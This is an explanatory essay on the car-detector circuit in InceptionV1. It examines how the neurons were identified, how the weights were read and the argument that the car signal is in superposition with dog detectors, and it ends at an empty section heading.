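# The car-detector circuit in InceptionV1

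## The network, the neuron and the pictures that identified it

The car-detector circuit is a small group of connected neurons in InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining the outputs of three neurons in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

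*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents the circuit as one of three worked examples of how to read a trained network from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It calls the spreading in the last step superposition. The example takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay. How much it establishes depends first on whether the neurons detect what their labels suggest.

### InceptionV1 and its neurons

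Researchers at Google introduced InceptionV1 in 2014, under the name GoogLeNet, and won that year's ImageNet competition with it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the network assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". The image data passes through about ten layers, each made of hundreds of neurons, according to Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

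Three consecutive layers matter for the car circuit. In order from the image towards the label, they are mixed4b, which contains the window, body and wheel detectors; mixed4c, which contains the car neuron; and mixed4d, which contains the dog detectors. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and number. The car neuron is 4c:447, and its three inputs are 4b:237 (windows), 4b:491 (car bodies) and 4b:373 (wheels). The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public catalogue of pictures of every neuron in several vision networks, uses a claim about 4c:447 as its example of one that other people should be able to check. The numbers matter for such checks because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and unit 447 in one may not match unit 447 in another.

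InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position of the image. A single neuron (also called a "unit" or "channel") produces a map of values, high where the pattern it responds to appears and low elsewhere. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, gives the size of InceptionV1 as around 10,000 neurons, counting each neuron once regardless of how many positions it covers.

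Leaving aside an intermediate step inside each layer, the value of neuron $j$ at position $p$ is

$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, $d$ runs over the nearby positions, $w_{ij}(d)$ is the weight from neuron $i$ at offset $d$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The network adds up the weighted inputs, then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces any negative total with zero. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given offset excites the later neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights between any pair of neurons form a grid, called the weight map, with one entry per relative position.

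A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, either as one neuron or as a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

### Identifying neurons before reading weights

In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work and described the mechanisms behind several more neurons. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits and studied curve-detecting neurons in detail. Ludwig Schubert analysed a less intuitive family of neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. All four were at OpenAI when the essay appeared in March 2020.

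The essay makes three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second is that features connect through weights to form circuits, which researchers can study in the same way. The third, which Olah and colleagues called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They described all three claims as deliberately speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality. The car circuit illustrates the second claim.

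When the essay was written, some researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others held that networks respond mostly to texture and local patterns and that the celebrated examples were misreadings. The essay attributes part of this dispute to a lack of clear language for telling an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The distinction applies directly to 4c:447, because a neuron that detected only shiny painted metal would also fire for a great many cars.

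In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, Olah described the method as two difficult steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights connecting them. One slide imitates a computer program in which every variable has a name, such as `is_window`, `is_wheel` or `is_car`, and every definition is a row of question marks. The weights should replace the question marks, but a weight between unit 373 and unit 447 can't be interpreted until someone knows what the two units respond to. The first layer is the exception because its inputs are pixels, whose meaning is already known. This is why researchers had long looked at first-layer weights and seldom at any others.

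Interpreting the weights depends on having identified the earlier neurons correctly. If 4b:373 responds to any dark disc, then the reading "wheels at the bottom excite the car neuron" is wrong, however carefully someone reads the weights. Asked a similar question in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that defining the car neuron in terms of windows, wheels and car body is only as good as the understanding of those three, and that checking them means going back layer by layer, if necessary all the way to the image. He conceded that this is a lot of work.

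By the time of the CVPR talk, the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well". They had covered roughly 80 percent of the early layers, so coverage of the later layers, where the car neuron is, must have been below the overall 30 percent. The circuits they could follow in full were also small. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest carefully understood circuit had about 50,000 parameters.

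### Feature visualization and dataset examples

Researchers identify what a neuron detects mainly from two kinds of picture. The first is made by feature visualization, also known as activation maximization. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to make the chosen neuron fire more strongly, changes the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. The result is an artificial image that strongly activates the neuron.

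Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without further constraints, tends to give high-frequency noise that people can't interpret, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains. The usual remedy, which Olah and others published in 2017, is to apply random transformations to the image after each step, so that only patterns that survive them can build up. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that constraints researchers design by hand to keep the images natural may introduce biases. Some of what makes a picture look like a car could then come from the constraint.

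The second kind is the dataset example, a real photograph that makes the neuron fire. Photographs of cars also contain roads, shadows and number plates, so a strong response does not show which part of the picture caused it. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379, one of the curve detectors, show clocks, and someone who saw only those photographs could easily mistake it for a clock detector.

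Dataset examples and feature visualization partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Olah cited neuron 4b:409, whose dataset examples are dogs' heads. The same photographs would turn up if the neuron detected snouts over a wide area, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its feature visualization shows snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which favours the dog-head reading. For a possible car detector, the corresponding question is whether the optimized image has windows, body and wheels in roughly the right places or just scattered hubcaps. Everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire in a way that a photograph is not.

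Feature visualization is weaker at revealing a second, unrelated cause of firing. Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responds to the fronts of cars and also to cat faces and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to a single thing pure. An optimized image of a car front would accurately show only one of the three things 4e:55 responds to. Dataset examples are the natural way to check for the others, provided one looks beyond the top few photographs to those that excite the neuron only moderately.

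The meaning that dataset examples suggest for a neuron can depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, and found that they suggested a different meaning in each of three text collections. The same concern applies to InceptionV1, though it is a very different network, because dataset examples for 4c:447 normally come from ImageNet and can only show what ImageNet contains.

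### Tests of the pictures

Leavitt and Morcos warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that pictures of single neurons encourage people to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron does, that the neuron handles one well-defined part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the whole network. They repeated Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise. The "optimal" image for that neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static it fires for in practice.

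*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested how well pictures help people predict what excites a neuron. Participants saw images that strongly excite a neuron and chose which of two new photographs would excite it too. With synthetic images they were right 82 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. With natural photographs they were more accurate, faster and more confident. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) used a harder task, in which people predicted how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's response. Accuracy was 68 percent with feature visualizations and 60 percent with no pictures, a small gain for a method promoted mainly for isolating causes. Simpler kinds of picture helped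 about as much.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualization on InceptionV1. They began by showing that anyone with access to a network can make its visualizations show whatever they like. They wired six units together, one of them a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. On photographs, the altered unit responds to feathers, as the original did. During optimization it follows a different unit, so its visualization shows a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Nobody had altered InceptionV1 in this way before Olah's team studied it, so for the car neuron the result shows only that a neuron's visualization can differ from what it responds to in photographs.

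Their second test is more worrying, because it uses the unaltered network. If a synthetic image of a cat is a good guide to how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

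They ran this check on units in the last layer, where each unit has a known label, so the result does not directly apply to hidden neurons like 4c:447. A comparable check on the car neuron would test whether its synthetic image and a set of car photographs excite the same window, body and wheel neurons in mixed4b.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's responses to other images can be predicted from the images that drive it to its highest and lowest values. For function classes as broad as neural networks, any prediction rule will be off by at least half the unit's range for some function with the same two extreme images. Always guessing the midpoint of the range has a worst-case error no larger than any other rule's. The theorem covers only the worst case, and an actual trained network may be much easier to predict. It rules out a guarantee from the pictures alone,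 without further knowledge of the function, but for 4c:447 the weights provide such knowledge.

Their advice is to use feature visualization for exploring, not confirming, and to combine it with dataset examples, although those can mislead too. Olah does not claim much more for the method. In the later talk, he called the images "variable names" that are handier than "4c:447" and carry some causal evidence, but do not settle what a neuron does. He said that anyone who wants to be confident should investigate the neuron in detail, as the team did for the curve detectors.

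### The curve detectors and the car neuron compared

The curve detectors in layer mixed3b fire for curved lines of a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and described them as a general toolkit for testing other features. They gave much less evidence for their account of the car neuron.

| Argument | Curve detectors | Car neuron 4c:447 in the same essay |
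|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images reliably contain curves | An image serves as the neuron's label |
| Dataset examples | Strongest photographs show curves at the expected angle, moderate ones poorer curves | No discussion |
| Synthetic examples | Responses to drawn curves of varied angle, curvature and background | None reported |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector fades and the next takes over | None reported |
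| Implementation | Weights from earlier curve and line detectors | Weights from windows, car bodies and wheels |
| Use in later layers | Feeds detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature | Feeds neurons that mainly detect dogs |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand largely reproduce the behaviour | None reported |

The gap exists partly because a convincing car takes much more work to draw than a curve, which needs only a line of code. The essay acknowledges that some of these tests become laborious for complex features, and recommends relying on the arguments from weights, which remain easy to apply. It also suggests rendering dog heads from a 3D model to test a dog-head neuron. The same could be done with a car, and rendering it without wheels or upside down would test the proposed circuit quite directly.

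Even for curve detectors, *Zoom In* did not rule out a rare second cause of firing, and it noted many small weights whose role was not understood. In follow-up work, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the curve detector 3b:379 had responded to them, and then compared the labels with the neuron's activity. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and they revealed curve detectors that could not be seen by looking at neurons one at a time.

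The missing tests matter most for Olah and colleagues' claim that 4c:447 is a "pure neuron". Their argument about superposition depends on this claim, because they infer from it that the network first separates cars from everything else and only then mixes them with dogs. The claim covers everything that makes the neuron fire, weakly as well as strongly. An optimized image cannot establish purity in this sense, and the essay reports no survey of photographs for the car neuron that could.

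## Reading the circuit from the weights

The neurons in mixed4b with the largest weights to the car neuron, 4c:447, are the window, body and wheel detectors (4b:237, 4b:491 and 4b:373). Olah and colleagues concluded from three weight maps, one for each part, that 4c:447 responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom.

### Weight maps

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network, gives the grid of positions in mixed4b and mixed4c as 14 by 14. The image is 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. The network computes the car neuron at each position from the earlier neurons' values in the five-by-five block of positions centred there. Each earlier neuron therefore has 25 weights to the car neuron, which make up its weight map.

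Positive entries in the map excite the car neuron and negative ones inhibit it. Each entry's location is relative to the position where the network computes the car neuron. For example, if the top row of the windows map is positive, a window 32 pixels above that position raises the car neuron's value.

Other circuits in the network can be read the same way. In his talk, Olah showed the weights from a detector of right-facing dog heads to a detector of a dog's head and neck together. The head excites the later neuron only on the side of the neck where a head belongs.

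The summary "windows at the top, wheels at the bottom" covers only what excites the car neuron. Any inhibition must come from negative entries in the maps, which can matter just as much. Olah and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with finding the first recurring pattern in the network's circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. A detector can become more selective by gaining inhibitory inputs that respond to things resembling its target, while its excitatory inputs stay the same.

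The three maps cover only three inputs, which the researchers chose. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids this choice. At each place in the five-by-five block, the method treats the weights from all the earlier neurons as one direction and makes a feature visualization of it. For a car neuron, the resulting grid of pictures broadly shows windows above wheels, which supports the layout without anyone having to pick out the window and wheel detectors first. But each place gets only one picture, so the method fails where a neuron responds to two very different things at the same place, and it can't show whether the car neuron responds only to cars.

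### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how such weights can make the car neuron respond to layout. Each map has only three rows, and the neuron's bias (the constant added to the weighted inputs) is −3.

| Row | Windows | Car body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that each part detector has the value 1 in the row where its part appears and 0 elsewhere, and that the body is always in the middle row.

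| Picture | Weighted inputs | Total with bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Wheels alone, at the bottom | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Windows at the top, wheels at the bottom, no body | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The upright and upside-down cars contain the same parts, so the difference between 2 and 0 comes entirely from the layout. A neuron that only added up car parts would respond equally to both.

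The neuron is not a strict AND, though, because it still fires at half strength when the body is missing. Lowering the bias to −4 would fix this case, with the upright car giving 1 and windows and wheels without a body giving 0, but only if every part detector is either fully on or fully off. Real neurons take a range of values. With the original bias of −3, a wheel detector that fires at 2 instead of 1 gives 4 − 3 = 1 by itself, the same output as windows and wheels together. Because the neuron adds up its inputs, a strong enough response to one part can make up for the absence of another. How close 4c:447 comes to an AND depends on its bias and on how strongly the part detectors usually fire, which the weight maps don't show.

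The example also shows why inhibition is easy to miss. The total is −4 for the upside-down car and −1 for the lone wheels, but ReLU turns both into 0. Someone who saw only the neuron's output could not tell a picture that inhibits it from one that excites it too little. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) argues that this asymmetry makes standard interpretability tools poorly suited to inhibition, and that researchers have studied inhibition far less than excitation. The paper proposes using images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. In the example, an upright car with a second set of windows at the bottom would be such an image. The extra windows lower the output from 2 to 1, which makes the inhibition visible.

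### The bottleneck between the two layers

Researchers calculate the 25 weights from the window neuron to the car neuron using two other sets of weights, because the network does not store the 25 directly.

Each layer of this kind has four parallel branches. One applies a 1×1 convolution, which combines neurons at a single position. Two others apply a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution, and the last applies pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. The network then joins the four outputs into one long list. A 5×5 convolution over hundreds of inputs takes a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1×1 convolution in front of it to reduce the inputs to a few channels, which form a bottleneck.

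The table of channel counts in "Going Deeper with Convolutions" shows which branch of mixed4c contains the car neuron, unit 447. The 1×1 branch has 128 units, the 3×3 branch 256, the 5×5 branch 64 and the pooling branch 64. If the units are numbered from zero in that order, the 5×5 branch runs from unit 384 to unit 447, so the car neuron is its last unit. If the numbering started at one, unit 447 would still be in the 5×5 branch.

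The curve detectors in mixed3b provide a check on the branch order. Olah and colleagues describe them as the product of a 5×5 convolution. By the same count, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b runs from 320 to 415, which includes curve detectors 330, 342, 379 and 385.

The bottleneck in front of the car neuron, 4c:447, has 24 channels. All 512 neurons of mixed4b, including the three part detectors, reach it only through these channels, which also feed the branch's other 63 units. Many of those units probably have little to do with cars. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds that the branch seems to specialise in animals with a particular orientation or position.

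In symbols, let $a_i(p)$ be the value of neuron $i$ of mixed4b at position $p$. Bottleneck channel $k$ has the value

$$h_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; c_k + \sum_i u_{ki}\, a_i(p)\Big)$$

and the car neuron has the value

$$a_{447}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{k=1}^{24} \sum_d v_k(d)\, h_k(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $u_{ki}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to channel $k$, $v_k(d)$ is the weight from channel $k$ to the car neuron at offset $d$, and $b$ and $c_k$ are constants. If the first of the two ReLUs is left out, the two steps collapse into one, and the weight from neuron $i$ to the car neuron at offset $d$ becomes

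$$w_i(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{24} v_k(d)\, u_{ki}$$

The published weight maps show these numbers, which Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. In practice, they replace each non-linear step with the closest linear one and compute how much the later neuron changes when the earlier one does.

Olah and colleagues skip the bottleneck because its channels are hard to interpret. It squeezes so much information into so few channels that a single channel is often polysemantic. They point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections, which can't be considered individually. Going straight from the window neuron to the car neuron at least connects two neurons that have been labeled.

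The formula also shows that the windows, body and wheels maps are not independent, because they all mix the same 24 grids, $v_1$ to $v_{24}$, in different proportions. Changing any one stored weight during training alters many map entries at once. A small entry may therefore be a side effect of something the channel does for another input, rather than having a purpose of its own.

### What the missing ReLU can hide

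Leaving out a ReLU can make a real connection disappear from the map. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the wheel neuron feeds one bottleneck channel with weight 1 and another with weight −1, that both channels feed the car neuron with weight 1, and that the constants are zero. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the map shows no connection. But when only the wheel neuron fires, with value 1, the first channel has the value 1 and ReLU raises the second from −1 to 0, so the wheel neuron excites the car neuron with a total input of 1.

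The opposite error is also possible. Suppose one channel receives wheels with weight 1 and fur with weight −1, and feeds the car neuron with weight 2. The expanded weight from fur is −2, which looks like strong inhibition. But fur alone leaves the channel at 0 and has no effect on the car neuron. It can only cancel excitation from wheels at the same position.

For any photograph, the true effect of a small change in neuron $i$ is the same sum, but only over the channels that ReLU has not set to zero at that position. The expanded weight is sure to match this effect only where all 24 channels are active.

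Voss and colleagues found a real case of the first error elsewhere in the network. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, whichever side the detail is on. Neurons two layers earlier that respond to fine detail excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the earlier neurons seem to have no influence. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the strongest excitation that one neuron can exert on the other, or measuring the effect on individual images. For the car neuron, one could measure the effect of the window and wheel neurons across a few hundred car photographs and compare the averages with the published maps.

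Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their weights leave out one ReLU, but they don't estimate the resulting error for the car neuron. The error probably doesn't overturn the broad reading, since there is no particular reason it would place windows above wheels, as in real cars. Individual weights are less reliable, especially negative ones, because apparent inhibition may have an effect only when something else is already exciting the same channel.

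### Activity and omitted inputs

Even exact weights would not show how much each part contributes, because a contribution is a weight multiplied by an activity, and the maps contain only the weights. A detector with a weight of 2 that usually fires at 0.1 adds 0.2 to the total, while one with a weight of 0.5 that usually fires at 3 adds 1.5. The three maps would look the same whether the body detector mattered more than the wheel detector on most photographs or hardly mattered at all. Ranking the inputs by weight has the same weakness, because a neuron with modest weights that fires on nearly every picture may have more influence than one of the three named parts.

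The three maps also show only 75 of the expanded weights into the car neuron, 4c:447. It has 12,800 in total, one for each of the 512 neurons in mixed4b at each of 25 positions, so the maps cover about 0.6 percent. Voss and colleagues say that they generally look at the largest weights and that the long tail of small ones soon becomes impractical to inspect. They do not know how much the small weights matter, but suspect they could be important for polysemantic neurons.

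If each of the other 509 neurons added only 0.01, together they would add 5.09, slightly more than the windows, body and wheels of the upright car add in the example. In the real network, many of these contributions will have opposite signs and cancel. A total that stayed the same from one photograph to the next would not undermine the reading either, since it would act like a different bias. But if the total were low on most photographs and high on some particular kind without cars, the neuron would have a second cause of firing. It would then not be pure, even if the published reading of all three maps were correct.

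## How the car signal spreads into dog detectors

According to Olah and colleagues, mixed4d, the layer after the car neuron's layer, has no pure car detector. Instead, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. In their figure, Olah and colleagues connect the car neuron, 4c:447, to three of these (4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241). They don't say how many other neurons receive the signal.

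An earlier layer-by-layer description of InceptionV1, in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is consistent with this. In mixed4c, the appendix notes many wheel detectors, as well as neurons for palm trees, houses and dogs on leashes. Mixed4d is the first layer where it notes neurons that react to several unrelated things.

### Polysemantic neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, one layer later. *Feature Visualization* first showed what it responds to. Ordinary optimization tends to give one image per neuron, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a diversity term, which rewards a set of images for differing from one another. For 4e:55, the set contained cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later pointed out that the neuron's images contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and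 shiny car fronts, and argued that it therefore does not respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

The same procedure would be an easy test of the three mixed4d units. If the car signal affects them much, some of their images should contain cars.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret because two neurons are connected by only one weight map, however many things each responds to. Suppose that 4d:417 responds to dogs and cars and has a positive weight to 4e:55. The weight may be there to help 4e:55 respond to car fronts, but it also makes dogs excite 4e:55. If 4e:55 responds to three things, six pairings share the same weight, and changing it for one pairing changes it for the other five.

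### The case for superposition

Olah and colleagues argue that InceptionV1 had already separated out cars in mixed4c and mixed them with dogs afterwards. They conclude from this circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so this can only mean that nothing forced the mixing. They contrast InceptionV1 with an imaginary network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs were so intertwined that mixed neurons were hard to avoid.

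The argument holds only if 4c:447 responds only to cars, and the published pictures do not prove that it does. If it also fired weakly for dogs, some of the mixing would have happened before mixed4d.

"Zoom In" explains the mixing as a way to save neurons. ImageNet requires the network to tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart, which takes many neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the same neurons can carry both, and the network can use the neurons it saves for something more important.

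A layer's activity at one position in the image is a list of numbers, one per neuron, and a feature is a direction in the space of such lists. When two directions are perpendicular (orthogonal), a later neuron can respond to one without responding to the other. Mixed4d has 528 neurons, so at most 528 directions can be mutually perpendicular. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer could in principle hold far more features if they overlap slightly.

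The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. A car signal spread evenly over $k$ neurons has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. This is 0.1 for 100 neurons, but 0.58 for the three in the figure, which is far from perpendicular. So either the car signal reaches many more than three neurons, or the later layers must separate cars from dogs in some other way.

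### Four features in three neurons

ReLU can provide one. In an invented example, three neurons with values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each hold one dog feature. Dog 1 sets the first neuron to 1 and leaves the others at 0, and dogs 2 and 3 do the same for the second and third. A car adds 1 to all three, giving (1, 1, 1). Neurons in the next layer then read the features as

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad \text{dog 1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

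| In the picture | Three neurons | Car reading | Dog 1 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Car and dog 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Dogs 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each feature is read correctly when it appears alone, so three neurons represent four features. When a car and dog 1 appear together, the dog reading disappears and the car reading doubles.

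That failure comes from the choice of reading. If the next layer used $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$ for dog 1, it would get 1 for the dog alone, 0 for the car alone and 1 for both together. But no reading can fix the last row, because three dogs produce exactly the same activity as one car.

Olah and colleagues mention only the condition that cars and dogs don't appear together. In the example, the dog features also must not appear together. If the three neurons detected a snout, fur and a floppy ear, which most dogs show at once, the next layer would misclassify many dogs as cars. The scheme works much better if the neurons detect alternatives, such as heads facing in different directions.

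InceptionV1 computes these values separately at each position, so the condition on cars and dogs applies at each position rather than across the whole image. A photograph with a dog on the left and a car on the right need not cause confusion, but one of a dog with its head out of a car window might.

### Whether later layers recover the car

In the example, the car counts as stored because a later neuron can read it. In InceptionV1, the positive weights from 4c:447 into dog detectors show that the car neuron increases those detectors' activation, but not that a later neuron can read the car from them. The increase could be an error that training never removed, because it rarely changed the final label or because other inputs usually cancelled it. Olah and colleagues say that a later layer can retrieve the dog feature, but they don't present a later circuit that retrieves the car.

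Some information about cars gets through mixed4d, since 4e:55 responds to car fronts and its layer receives input only from mixed4d. That information may have come from 4c:447 through the dog detectors, but the wheel detectors in mixed4c also feed into mixed4d and could have supplied it instead.

The weights from mixed4d to mixed4e are the natural place to check whether the network uses the spread-out signal. If it does, mixed4e should contain a neuron that responds to cars and is excited by 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. That neuron should also have inhibitory inputs or a bias low enough to keep it silent when only one of the three fires for a dog.

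### Toy models

Olah was also among the researchers who wrote in 2022 that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, so they did not consider the car circuit to be one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks with artificial data, where the researchers could choose the features.

Each input $x$ was a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network squeezed the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then tried to reconstruct it as

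$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Training penalised errors on important features more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were, meaning how often each was zero. When the features were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

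In the smallest case, the network can store two features in one dimension as $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It can recover either feature when the other is 0, but if both equal 1, then $h$ is 0 and both are lost. This is the same kind of tradeoff as with the car and dog 1. InceptionV1 can't use exactly this method, because the outputs of mixed4d have already passed through a ReLU and can't be negative.

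In a second set of experiments, closer to the car circuit, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons, each followed by a ReLU. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. Many had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest responses would come almost entirely from its primary feature, and the secondary features would appear only among its weaker responses. A neuron that "seems to primarily" detect dogs and also carries some car signal would fit this description well. It would look like an ordinary dog detector to anyone who checked only the photographs that activate it most strongly.

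The toy networks fit this case less well in another respect. At moderate sparsity, they gave the most important features their own dimensions and made the less important ones share. Dog features must be among the most important in a network that has to distinguish a hundred kinds of dog, so one might expect cars to share neurons with other minor features instead. Sharing with dogs makes more sense if the features in mixed4d are very sparse, because the toy networks put every feature into superposition when features were very sparse.

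Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. They did find their results consistent with InceptionV1, where the fraction of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers detect rarer features, which can be superposed with less interference. In his 2023 talk, Olah still said superposition was hard to study directly in real models, though there was "suggestive evidence" that it happens in large ones.

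### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which researchers often conflate. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature.

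Suppose a dog sets two neurons to (2, 1) and a car sets them to (1, 2). Both neurons respond to dogs and cars, but the two signals can still be separated. The formula $(2x_1 - x_2)/3$ gives 1 for a dog and 0 for a car, and $(2x_2 - x_1)/3$ does the reverse. A dog and a car together give (3, 3), and both formulas then give 1. Because there are as many neurons as features, mixing the features loses no information, but it doesn't save any neurons either.

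This pair of neurons would show the same pattern that Olah and colleagues saw in mixed4d, a car signal spread over neurons that also respond to dogs. Demonstrating superposition in the strict sense would require evidence that mixed4d holds more than 528 features, and the essay doesn't count them.

Chan gives other ways neurons can become polysemantic. Training may settle on a solution that works well enough but mixes features unnecessarily. A network may also represent features in ways that a direction can't capture. Chan cites an experiment by the company Conjecture in which multiplying the activity of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant could change a photograph's label from Shetland sheepdog to dishrag. Scaling leaves the direction unchanged, so the output of the later layers depended on more than direction. Chan has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in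 a real model, and thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

A year later, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did find a case in a small trained network. The network had 16 true-or-false inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and they trained it to detect whether both inputs were true in at least one of eight pairs. Eight neurons would have been enough, one per pair, but the trained network used overlapping groups of neurons. For example, the pair of inputs 3 and 11 relied on six neurons with positive weights, one of which also responded to three other pairs.

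Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to land on an overlapping solution, and stay there, because there are many more overlapping solutions than tidy ones. They believe this but say it still needs evidence. In the car circuit, it would mean that the car signal spread into dog detectors because there are many more ways to spread it out than to give it its own neuron, rather than because the network was short of neurons.

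This explanation does not easily account for the previous layer. If training strongly favoured overlapping solutions, it is odd that mixed4c has a pure car neuron, assuming that 4c:447 is pure. The capacity argument has a similar problem, because mixed4c has 512 neurons, slightly fewer than mixed4d, yet could apparently dedicate one to cars. The argument could still hold if mixed4d has to represent more features, but the essay does not give that count either.

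Retraining InceptionV1 with a much wider mixed4d would help decide between the two explanations. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, a pure car detector should tend to appear as the layer grows. If overlapping solutions are just easier to find, the car signal should stay spread out.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

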